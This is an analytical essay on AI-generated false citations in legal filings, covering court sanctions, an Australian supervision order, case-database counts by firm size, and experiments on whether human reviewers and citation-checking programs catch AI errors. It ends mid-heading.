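When a court orders a lawyer to take training, it replaces the instruction that a firm might have given. In *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations* (2025), according to Advocate's *AI in the courts*, a federal court in Pennsylvania fined a lawyer $2,500 and sent him on a course about AI. A course suits a lawyer who really has not heard of fabricated citations, as Mostafavi said he had not, but is less useful for one who knows the rule and ignores it. Nor does a lawyer need a long course to learn what Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington School of Law, calls the only consensus on AI ethics in Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), which is "You have to make sure it's correct."

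Certification looks more like a firm's sign-off procedure. According to Ham, the judge who fined Hagens Berman and one of its lawyers also required certificates with all their later briefs. In a firm, such an order can prompt a second person to get involved. A solo practitioner would sign both the brief and the certificate confirming that the signature on the brief was justified.

The Florida court's order to Keefe suggests a better version. A lawyer cannot mark the supporting passage in a case that does not exist, and will struggle to find one in a case about something else. Wilson's 1,395 pages show why the court should ask for marked passages, not just copies. One Texas lawyer in 404 Media's collection now requires his staff to give him a printout of each case with the relevant passage highlighted. A court could ask a solo lawyer to do this for every brief over the following year, though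 someone at the court would have to check a few of the printouts.

Some judges have also made lawyers warn other courts. Ropes & Gray reports that Judge Chappell, a federal judge in Florida, ordered a lawyer to take a class on legal ethics and AI, and to attach her order to any new complaint he filed in her district for two years. An Arizona judge went further and told a lawyer to send the order to every judge in her cases, according to the Daily Journal. Such orders make the lawyer's citations more likely to be checked, but courts and opponents have to do the checking. The orders don't help a client who receives a letter of advice or a will.

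### A supervisor by order

A solicitor known as Mr Dayal was standing in as an agent at a hearing to enforce property orders between a husband and wife. QLS Proctor's *Warning about relying on AI* (2024) describes how the judge, Amanda Humphreys, paused the hearing so the two sides could negotiate, and asked for any authorities she should read in the meantime. He handed up a one-page list. Neither she nor her staff could find the cases, and he did not supply copies when asked. When she asked whether AI had produced the list, he said it had. The Victorian regulator dealt directly with his lack of a supervisor.

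*No, Just No*, a 2024 post on the blog barnoldlaw, quotes the later judgment, which records that the tool was part of the practice management software the lawyer subscribed to. He acknowledged that neither he nor another lawyer had reviewed the output, according to Barry Nilsson's *Artificial intelligence in legal practice*. Humphreys referred him to the state's legal regulator.

On 19 August 2025 the regulator, the Victorian Legal Services Board, changed the terms of Mr Dayal's practising certificate. According to its *Statement on the 'Mr Dayal' matter* (2025), he can no longer practise as a principal (a lawyer who may run a law practice), operate his own practice or handle trust money, which lawyers hold for clients. He may work only as an employee and must practise under supervision for two years, during which both he and his supervisor must report to the Board every quarter. The Board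 described its action as an Australian first.

The fines and courses in the other cases left the lawyer working as before, but this order makes another lawyer answerable for supervising him. The quarterly reports also let the Board ask about his work without waiting for a complaint, something disciplinary agencies in New York and New Jersey rarely did. The order covers all his legal work, including advice that no judge will read.

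The published terms do not specify, however, how much of the lawyer's work the supervisor must read, or whether anyone has to look up his citations. A supervisor who only signs eight quarterly reports would formally comply with the order without checking the work. In its *Commissioner Update* (2025), the Victorian Legal Services Board warned about principals who act as placeholders while somebody else runs the practice, and called this a practising certificate "for hire". It told principals to make sure that they have time to supervise, know the relevant area of law and control the practice's files and systems.

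The order is also severe for a single page of false citations. The solicitor loses his business, and any clients he had must find another lawyer or follow him to a new firm. He can practise only if somebody employs him, so until somebody does, the order works much like a suspension. The order will be two years old in August 2027, and even a clean record by then would be evidence from only one lawyer, who has every reason to be careful while the Board is watching.

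A lighter version would let the solicitor keep his practice but require an outside lawyer to approve his court documents and a sample of his advice. Some Florida courts already do something similar to people who represent themselves. According to RumbergerKirk's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*, one appeal court barred a litigant from filing anything more in related cases unless a member of the Florida Bar had reviewed and signed it. Another told its clerk to reject a litigant's future filings unless a lawyer had signed them. A similar rule for solo practitioners would cost less than closing the practice. The regulator would need to approve the reviewer, since a lawyer who chose and paid his own could easily pick one who signs without reading.

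## What case counts show about firm size

Amir Mostafavi and Kenneth Keefe apparently filed their briefs with nobody checking them. But about half of American lawyers in private practice also work alone, so some of the lawyers caught with fabricated citations were bound to be solo practitioners. Solo practitioners would have to appear in these cases more often than expected, given how many there are and how much they file, for the cases to suggest that working alone is risky.

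### Charlotin's database

Most counts of these errors start from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, set up in 2025. In *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert (2026) reports that Charlotin realised how little data there was on hallucinations while discussing the limits of language models that April.

Charlotin includes a case if a court or tribunal has discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and has found or implied that a party relied on invented material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he calls a judgement call. He leaves out fake citations unconnected with AI and errors that no judge wrote about. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is best in the United States, where court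 records are easier to get.

The database listed 129 cases in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By 29 December it listed 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total passed 1,500 in May 2026 and 2,200 in October. Robert reported the latest total, 2,334, on 23 November 2026.

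Separate counts also rose, which suggests that the list didn't grow only because its keeper got better at searching. Bloomberg Law counted 31 instances in the first quarter of 2025 and 167 in the third, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Caught Misusing AI Fuel Emerging Legal Education Sector*. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* puts the number for US federal courts alone at more than 225 in the first quarter of 2026.

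The rise may be over. Charlotin's figures for 2026 fall from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

Part of the fall probably comes from delays in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database listed only 712 at the end of December, so Charlotin must have added about a quarter of the 944 later. The recent quarters will probably grow too. Delay is unlikely to explain the whole fall, though. At its current pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200 cases, and late additions would have to nearly double that number to match the third quarter.

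The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. *Commit or Abstain?* notes that 933 of the 2,203 matters listed in October involved a real authority cited for something it does not support, an error that a database lookup won't reveal.

Case counts also don't measure how many false citations lawyers filed. A Canadian study described in Law360 Canada found 211 fictitious citations in 111 decisions, but in 54 of those decisions the court mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them.

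### Lawyers and people representing themselves

Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 US entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The remaining 20 or so involved others, such as expert witnesses and judges.

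The proportions have barely changed since October 2025, when Pfefferkorn found 160 US entries for people representing themselves and 117 for lawyers and paralegals. Lawyers' share of these two groups' combined entries was 42 percent then and 40 percent a year later. So the problem has grown at about the same rate among people with and without professional training.

The full total is therefore a poor measure of unsupervised professional work, because most of the people in it were never professionals. The entries for lawyers are not all findings of misconduct either. Some record only a warning, and Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 were marked as leading to a professional sanction.

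Vaquill did not look at firm size because the database does not record it. Finding it requires looking up each lawyer's practice separately, as Pfefferkorn did.

### Pfefferkorn's count

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, downloaded the database on 9 October 2025. She kept US orders dated from June 2023 to 7 October 2025 that involved a lawyer, a paralegal or a federal defender. This gave her 117 cases, or 114 after she removed one duplicate and two that turned out to concern people representing themselves. She also left out entries about expert witnesses, which excluded some well-known cases.

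She then read the court orders to find out which lawyers were responsible and where they worked, and searched the court dockets if the orders didn't say. She took the number of lawyers at each firm from its website or an industry source such as NALP's directory of legal employers. She sometimes had to guess that a lawyer practiced alone, typically because the lawyer had no website and the practice had a name like "Law Office of Jane Smith".

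When a case involved more than one firm, Pfefferkorn counted all of them unless the court blamed only one. The total was 129 firms and government offices.

| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101 to 200 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 201 to 500 | 3 | 2.3% |
| 501 to 700 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 701 to 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| More than 1,000 | 2 | 1.6% |
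| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Ninety percent of the practices had 25 lawyers or fewer. Five lawyers, all solo or in small firms, appeared in more than one case, and one of them was responsible for four cases within 30 days. The table counts incidents, so a few careless people are counted several times.

Pfefferkorn concluded that the typical offender was a solo or small practice that used ChatGPT while representing a plaintiff. She attributed this to heavy caseloads, too little support and trust in unreliable tools. Her sample is now dated, since the database has about five times as many US lawyer entries as she analysed. No one seems to have published a recount by firm size.

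### How many lawyers work alone

She notes that small and solo practices dominate the profession as a whole, but her study gives no figures for its breakdown by firm size. For comparison, the American Bar Foundation's *Lawyer Statistical Report* for 2000 put 48 percent of private practitioners in solo practice and 14 percent in firms of more than 100 lawyers. The Foundation's 2005 count put those shares at 49 and 16 percent.

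The next table compares practices instead of lawyers and leaves out Pfefferkorn's two government offices. In 2000 there were roughly 325,000 solo practices and 47,500 firms with two or more lawyers, so about 87 percent of all practices were solo. A ratio above 1 means practices of that size appear more often than expected from their share of the profession. Some entries are ranges because the Foundation divided firms at 20 and 50 lawyers and Pfefferkorn at 25.

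| Size of practice | Share of AI cases | Share of lawyers | Ratio | Share of practices | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 51% | 48% | 1.1 | 87% | 0.6 |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 40% | 28–34% | 1.2–1.4 | 12–13% | About 3 |
| 26 to 100 | 3% | 4–10% | 0.3–0.8 | Under 1% | About 5 or more |
| More than 100 | 6% | 14% | 0.4 | About 0.1% | About 40 |

Solo practitioners are barely over-represented compared with their share of all lawyers. The sample has only 127 practices, so chance could easily move the solo share by nine points in either direction. Wrong guesses about who is solo could also change it. If ten of the 65 solos had a colleague, the solo share would fall to 43 percent, below their share of the profession.

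Solos make up a smaller share of the cases than of all practices, while the largest firms' share of cases is about 40 times their share of practices. This comparison is unfair to large firms, because a firm of 500 lawyers has far more chances to file a bad brief than a solo does. Cases per lawyer is a better measure of how risky a kind of practice is, though cases per practice might be more useful to an insurer that sells one policy to each practice.

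The rate of these errors per lawyer seems to stay the same or rise a little between solo practice and small firms, and falls only in larger firms. This is some evidence against the simple version of the common theory that solo lawyers make more of these errors because nobody supervises them. If that were so, the rate should drop once a lawyer has colleagues.

Case counts by firm size are not strong evidence about supervision, because lawyers who have colleagues don't always have them read their work. Two partners who share an office may never read each other's briefs. Pfefferkorn's second band also groups these partners with firms of 25 lawyers, where an associate's draft probably goes to a partner. Splitting that band at five lawyers would be more informative, though it would leave few cases in each half.

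### Filings, types of case and AI use

The number of lawyers is still only a rough stand-in for the number of briefs they write. Per lawyer, solos appear in Pfefferkorn's sample about 2.7 times as often as lawyers in firms of more than 100. But a large firm may put several lawyers on a brief that a solo would write alone, and many of its lawyers negotiate deals and never go to court. If large firms use 2.7 times as many lawyers per brief, the two groups have the same error rate per brief. That level of staffing doesn't seem unusual, so it could explain the whole gap. But many solos mainly write wills or handle house sales, so the error rate among solos who litigate would be higher than it looks.

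The kind of case also matters. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 64 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases and defendants' lawyers in 35. The other 15, such as bankruptcies, fit neither label. Small practices often represent individuals suing a company or an employer, frequently for a share of any winnings, which gives them good reason to spend as little time as possible on each brief. Defendants' lawyers are more likely to bill by the hour, so they are more likely to be paid for the time they spend checking citations.

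The errors Vaquill counted occurred in several areas of law. Among the 587 lawyer entries, the most common categories were contract disputes (135), personal injury and similar claims (76), civil rights (68) and employment (61). As Vaquill says, these are not rates, because nobody knows how many filings in each area involve AI.

Accounting for differences in AI use probably has the opposite effect. Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, reported in 2025 that 93 percent of mid-sized firms had adopted AI, against 71 percent of solo practitioners. If large firms adopt it at the same rate as mid-sized ones, counting only lawyers with access to AI widens the gap between solos and large firms from a factor of 2.7 to about 3.5. But adoption here includes both using AI to summarise emails and using it to write briefs.

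Solo lawyers may also use different tools from lawyers at large firms. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases identified the software, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT. A large firm is more likely to pay for a product connected to a legal database, and this difference in resources would reduce the number of false citations before any partner saw the draft.

### Who gets caught

A case enters the database only after someone notices the error and a judge writes about it. Both steps are more likely for some firms than for others.

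When a solo practitioner sues a large company, the company's lawyers have the staff to look up every citation in the solo practitioner's briefs. The solo practitioner is best placed to catch mistakes in the company's briefs, but may be too busy to check them. Errors in large firms' briefs could therefore go unnoticed more often than errors in solo practitioners' briefs. They may be caught more often in disputes between two large firms, where both sides have the staff to check.

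Large firms may also be better at correcting an error quietly. A firm with a general counsel knows to withdraw a filing within the 21 days that Rule 11 allows, or to send the court a corrected version and an apology at once. If the judge accepts the correction without comment, Charlotin has nothing to record. Sullivan & Cromwell's corrections became public because the firm wrote to the court in a closely watched bankruptcy.

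If judges write about large firms' errors only 37 percent as often as they write about solos' errors, that alone would produce the 2.7-fold gap. The true figure is unknown and could be much closer to 100 percent. Journalists and opponents have strong reasons to publicise a famous firm's errors, so some large-firm errors may be more visible than a solo's.

### Discipline before AI

Solo and small-firm lawyers were over-represented in professional discipline long before they could use ChatGPT. The State Bar of California reported in 2001 that solo practitioners made up a much larger share of the lawyers it prosecuted than of the state's lawyers in private practice. The Australian study by Sklar and colleagues is consistent with this pattern.

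Lack of supervision is one explanation for the difference in case counts, since a colleague might notice an unanswered letter or a missed deadline. But differences between clients may explain more of it. Small practices tend to serve individuals with a great deal at stake in a divorce, a prosecution or an immigration case, and an unhappy client can complain to the regulator for free. A company that is unhappy with a large firm can demand a lower bill or take its business elsewhere, so it has little reason to seek a disciplinary hearing.

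Money and staff matter too. A solo practitioner who falls ill may have nobody to cover the work, and one without a bookkeeper is more likely to make mistakes with clients' funds. Solo lawyers may also be easier to discipline, since regulators don't have to work out who in a firm was at fault, a problem Schneyer described.

Unlike ordinary complaints, AI cases hardly depend on how upset the client is, because an opponent or a judge usually finds the error. If unhappy clients were the main reason solo lawyers stand out in ordinary discipline, solo lawyers should stand out less in the AI cases. The comparison with the number of lawyers roughly fits this, though the sample is small and the regulators' figures come from different places and periods.

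### Separating supervision from resources

Large firms have both more supervision and more money, so comparing firms by size can't separate the effects of the two. A solo practitioner may lack a second reader, a subscription to a legal database and the time to use it.

Researchers could get better data by taking a random sample of briefs from court dockets and looking up every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. Differences in who gets caught would then not affect the results. The dockets would also show how many lawyers appeared in each case. Researchers could then survey the same lawyers about whether they had used AI, which databases they paid for, and whether anyone except the author had read the brief.

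The most useful comparisons would be between practices that are the same size but differ in supervision. Some solo practitioners pay an outside lawyer to read their drafts, while others with the same databases and caseload don't. Some ten-lawyer firms require a second reader, while others let partners work without one. Following lawyers who leave a firm to work for themselves would help less, because they usually lose the firm's library and support staff along with its supervision.

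Lawyers who pay for an outside reader may already be more careful than those who don't, so only a randomised trial could show whether the reader reduces errors. Researchers could give one group of solo practitioners an outside reader for every brief, a second group the same amount of money to spend on databases or research help, and a third group nothing. A lower error rate in the first group than in the second would show that an outside reader reduces errors more than the same money spent on those alternatives.

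If 2 percent of briefs contain a false citation and having a reader check them halves that rate, such a trial would need about 2,300 briefs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if the same few lawyers made most of the errors. One lawyer had four cases in 30 days, which suggests this may be so.

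## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of errors the reviewer finds before the work goes out. Researchers can't determine it from court records, but they can measure it by planting known errors in a draft. They have tested citation-checking programs this way and run similar experiments on doctors who receive AI advice, but have done very little of this with lawyers or accountants.

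### Programs that check citations

Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT's citations are false. They also found that its newer versions put more citations in each document and drew them from less famous cases, which take longer to verify, so they built a test for software that might verify citations.

Researchers took 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements of what a case had decided, all written by older AI models and most of them wrong. The programs had to mark every error in 390 of these 1,300 passages.

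One program was an agent running on GPT-5 that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, taking up to 30 steps per excerpt. It found 84.4 percent of the planted errors (its recall), but only 40.8 percent of its flags marked a real error (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 55.0 percent. F1 stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a program can't score well by flagging everything.

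The paper doesn't explain how it averaged these scores, so an excerpt with one error could count as much as an excerpt with six. But the recall rates for the five types of error are consistent with whole numbers of caught errors that add up to 265 of the 314 planted, or 84.4 percent, so every error seems to count equally. At 40.8 percent precision, 265 correct flags imply roughly 385 false ones, or about one per excerpt, and half of the excerpts contained no more than two citations.

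Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, a commercial agent, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Found: non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Found: case name and reference don't match | 100% | 83.8% |
| Found: altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Found: misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Found: wrong page reference | 52.8% | 3.6% |
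| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |

Claude Code has the better F1 score because it raised far fewer false alarms, but it missed more than a third of the errors. A lawyer who is mainly afraid of filing a fake case might still prefer the GPT-5 agent.

The perfect scores for non-existent cases probably overstate how well the programs would detect a model's own inventions. The researchers made up these references by combining random numbers with law reports that don't exist, so a program could reject many of them without a search. The cases that a model invents usually cite a real series of reports. The altered quotations, however, were subtler than the wholesale inventions in *Noland*, differing from the originals by only a word or two.

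### How often newer models guess

Newer models have replaced both models in the table, and nobody seems to have published the newer models' scores on the same test. *Commit or Abstain?*, from autumn 2026, has more recent figures for a related problem. It used passages from court opinions that cite a case, with the description of that case's holding removed. The model had to pick the right holding from five candidates or answer that none fitted. The right holding was missing from the candidates for 1,670 of the 5,314 passages.

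On those 1,670 passages, the six text-writing models still picked a holding between 38 and 86 percent of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often and the old GPT-4o-mini most often. The study also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Of these, Jev picked a wrong holding least often, 30 percent of the time. But it answered "none" for 26 percent of the passages where the right holding was among the options, while each text-writing model did so for fewer than 8 percent.

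Most of these models were cheap and ran on low reasoning settings, so they don't represent the best a lawyer can buy. Claude Fable 5.2 almost never invented a statute section in the test on Thai law, but choosing a real case that doesn't support the point is a different error.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one would check a person's work. The best experiments on it come from medicine.

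*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. Graders who didn't know each doctor's group gave these doctors an average score of 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the doctors who saw unaltered suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points.

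Some of that gap may not be automation bias. The comparison group received mostly good advice, so a doctor who spotted an error and ignored the suggestion would still have lacked help that the comparison group had. The trial had no third group working without AI, so it could not separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment that measured the harm more directly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. This gives some support to having a senior colleague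 review the work, although even the very experienced readers misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

Real systems may do less damage than planted errors suggest. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3 percent. The researchers counted only 12 readings in which a pathologist was misled into adopting the AI's mistake, about one for every ten mistakes. Pathologists may have misread some of the other slides even without the AI. Still, one in ten is very different from the radiologists' results, which is a reason not to apply a catch rate from one setting to another.

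Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, doctors who thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23.

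These groups are small, and the comparison was not randomized because the doctors formed their own opinions of the sources. A hard question could produce both a convincing source and an unsure doctor. But these doctors misjudged some sources even with the sources in front of them, which is worrying for law, where the usual advice is to check an AI answer against its citations.

One remedy has worked in a randomised trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes 72 doctors who worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both the accuracy figure and the signal,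 the trial can't separate the two effects.

### Lawyers who check their own drafts

An author-checker prompts a model and then checks the result. Every solo practitioner without outside help is in this position, as were the participants in the main experiments on legal work.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2025, reports a randomised trial with upper-level law students. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, the 127 participants each did six tasks typical of a junior associate, such as writing a client email, a memo or a motion. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, which bases its answers on retrieved legal sources. Both tools improved the quality of the work on most tasks. The finished work contained 11 invented facts or sources when participants used o1-preview,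 three when they used Vincent AI and four when they worked without AI.

If everyone finished, each of those totals comes from about 254 pieces of work. That makes invention rare in every group, and the difference between 11 and 4 is small enough to be chance. The totals count only the inventions left in the finished work, so they don't show what share of inventions the students caught. Three remaining inventions could mean that the students were careful or that Vincent AI made few to begin with.

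Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes a second trial, at the University of Minnesota, in which about 100 law students wrote a memo without AI and then had 20 minutes to revise it with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that weak memos often improved and strong ones sometimes got worse. Schwarcz, who also worked on this trial, suggested in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* that tiredness and time pressure may have contributed.

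Chance could also produce this pattern. Some students with top marks on the first memo were partly lucky, so their next marks would tend to fall whatever they did. Because every student revised with AI, there was no comparison group to measure that effect. The finding that AI revision harms good work is therefore tentative, though it fits the court cases in which lawyers introduced errors by polishing a finished draft.

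### Independent second reviewers

No published trial seems to have measured how many errors a second lawyer or auditor finds in a colleague's AI draft, although this number matters most for the supervisory duty. *From Process to Evidence* notes more broadly that existing legal studies measure how often particular tools fail but not how likely anyone is to notice.

The closest substitute is a study of court staff's work. In Los Angeles, companies that buy old debts ask the court for judgment when the debtor does not respond. Court attorneys have an average of four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in a file of about 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Four percent had a defect that should have prevented judgment, 10 percent should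 have led to a smaller award, and 32 percent needed a correction before judgment was granted.

The researchers then had 66 law students review such files, with or without an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passages. On the average requirement, the students with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster. The assistant helped most on requirements that involved a lot of searching, where it cut errors by up to 62 percent.

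These reviewers were independent in the sense that matters for supervision, because they had not written the filings and had no reason to want them approved. But the AI was helping them review, so the experiment did not test whether they could catch errors in AI drafts. The students also had more time than the court's staff do. The law students who prepared the answer key spent 14 minutes on each file, and the researchers still needed three students per file to settle disagreements. A partner who spends four minutes on a brief will probably catch fewer errors than one who spends fourteen.

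### How long a reviewer keeps looking

Reviewers also have less reason to look for errors when they expect few. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a simple model of this. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q, and finding an error takes κ minutes on average. A reviewer who checks for V minutes then finds an existing error with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). Fixing the error takes R minutes, while missing it means losing c minutes later. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only while the probability of an undetected error is above κ/(c − R).

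In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so the reviewer should stop when that chance falls to about 0.85 percent. If one draft in ten has an error, this takes about 12 minutes and the reviewer catches 92 percent of errors. If one draft in a hundred has an error, it takes less than a minute and the reviewer catches 15 percent. Either way, 0.85 percent of finished work contains an error. In this model, a better AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the AI is good enough that checking isn't worthwhile.

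The result depends on who bears the loss from a missed error. The 600 minutes count everyone's loss, including a client's or a judge's. A reviewer who expects to bear only 60 of them has a stopping point of 10 percent and would not check either draft. Sanctions and malpractice claims shift more of the loss onto the person who decides whether to check.

Lijo tested part of the model with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written financial briefs against company filings. When the reviewer's instructions gave the drafting model's true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they described the drafter as ten times more reliable than it was, the reviewer checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment used one AI model with the costs written into its prompt, so it is not evidence about auditors. It does suggest that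 a company could weaken its own checking program by overstating the drafting model's reliability.

### Could a program replace the colleague?

For a solo practitioner, the realistic alternative to a program is often no second check. A program can look up every citation, even late at night before a deadline, including those a colleague might skip out of trust in the author. Nobody has shown that a human colleague would catch more errors. Both agents in the citation test found more than 90 percent of the non-existent cases, the error most likely to get a lawyer sanctioned. The GPT-5 agent also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as misspelled case names and wrong volume numbers.

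*AI Consilium* (2026) also offers some support from medicine. It summarises a randomised trial in which doctors' diagnoses improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. Doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, which raises doubts about how much the doctors added.

The case is good enough that a solo practitioner who drafts with AI should probably run a citation checker on every filing, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the checker does everything a colleague would.

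The most obvious drawback is false alarms. If the test excerpts contained a typical share of the full set's citations, the GPT-5 agent would raise about 15 false alarms on a brief with 40 genuine citations, and Claude Code would raise two or three. Looking up 15 citations is still less work than looking up 40. But as drafting models make fewer errors, a larger share of the flags will be false, and a busy lawyer may start dismissing them. In a firm, someone else could ask why the author ignored a flag.

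Access to legal databases is a harder problem for small practices. About a tenth of the citations in the original briefs were missing from CourtListener, often because they used the numbering of Westlaw or Lexis, which charge for access. When a genuine citation was missing, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged it 66 percent of the time, the GPT-5 agent 25 percent and Claude Code 11 percent. Many page numbers also appear only in the paid services, which explains the poor results on page references. Access can be improved, as in Canada, where lawyers' regulators fund CanLII, a free database with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001.

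Full briefs would also be harder for these agents than excerpts were. The GPT-5 agent ran out of steps on 29.5 percent of the excerpts, although most contained only a few citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. Splitting a brief into pieces would help but cost more.

A checking model may also share the drafting model's mistakes. In *Commit or Abstain?*, accepting a text-writing model's answer only when a decision model agreed with it cut wrong citations by half. That reduction is useful but smaller than one would expect if the models' errors were unrelated. Even a second model that picked one of the five holdings at random would match the first model's wrong choice only a fifth of the time, removing 80 percent of the wrong citations. The two kinds of model seem prone to choosing the same wrong holdings. In one example from the study, all six text-writing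 models chose the same wrong answer.

A plain database search avoids this problem for invented cases, but it can't show whether a real source supports the argument. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer of yes could cite a real rule that gives 30 days, but a neighbouring paragraph of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A checker that confirms the rule exists and contains the number 30 would approve the answer, and a client who came back on day 40 might wrongly give up on appealing. Taranukhin and Shwartz warn that AI judges share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect, and want an expert to confirm the riskiest claims.

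Omissions are even harder to catch. As *From Process to Evidence* explains, nothing in a draft points to an important case it leaves out, so a reviewer has to redo the research to find it. A colleague who practises in the same field might remember the case, but a citation checker would miss it because it only checks the citations in the draft.

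## What insurers' claims, questions and exclusions show

Colleagues and citation checkers miss errors, and when a missed error costs a client money, a professional liability insurer may have to pay. That gives the insurer a reason to find out how a practice checks its work.

### How an insurer can supervise a law firm

*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) describes several methods insurers can use besides asking questions and setting the premium. An insurer can refuse to offer cover, or make the firm pay the first part of every loss. While the policy runs, it can offer training, staff a hotline, or audit the firm's systems and demand changes. It can also decline to renew the policy. ALAS, a mutual insurer for large law firms, did this with 20 firms between 1992 and 2011. ALAS relied less on price, since every firm paid the same rate per lawyer for a given amount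 of cover.

An insurer could easily apply these methods to AI, for instance by asking who looks up the citations in an AI-assisted brief, but it would still depend on someone else to look them up. Baker and Swedloff say that insurers most want to cover firms whose lawyers already review each other's work effectively. A solo practice has no such review to encourage, so the insurer would have to persuade the lawyer to pay someone for it.

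Baker and Swedloff offered a framework for research, not proof that insurers make lawyers more careful. Swedloff's later *How Law Firms Purchase Malpractice Insurance and What it Means*, from Temple Law School, reports that large firms often ask for advice on preventing claims without pressure from the insurer. A lawsuit can damage a firm's reputation even if the insurer pays, and many partners have a lot of their own money invested in the firm.

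Sceptics argue that insurers' demands mostly offset carelessness that insurance itself causes. Suppose a lawyer without cover would look up 95 percent of citations. Once an insurer will pay for mistakes, the lawyer looks up only 80 percent, and the insurer's demands then raise the figure to 90, which is still lower than before the lawyer bought the policy. How far this applies to solo practitioners depends on how careful they would be without cover. A practitioner with few assets has little to lose from a large claim even when uninsured, so the insurer's demands might lead to more checking than the practitioner would do without insurance.

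Refusing to renew is a serious threat only if the firm can't buy cover elsewhere, much as Kraakman's gatekeepers are effective only if people can't avoid them. At present, firms probably can buy cover elsewhere. Eileen Garczynski, who surveys lawyers' insurers for the broker EPIC, says the market remains relatively stable because insurers have plenty of capacity (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*).

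### Why a solo practitioner is hard to supervise

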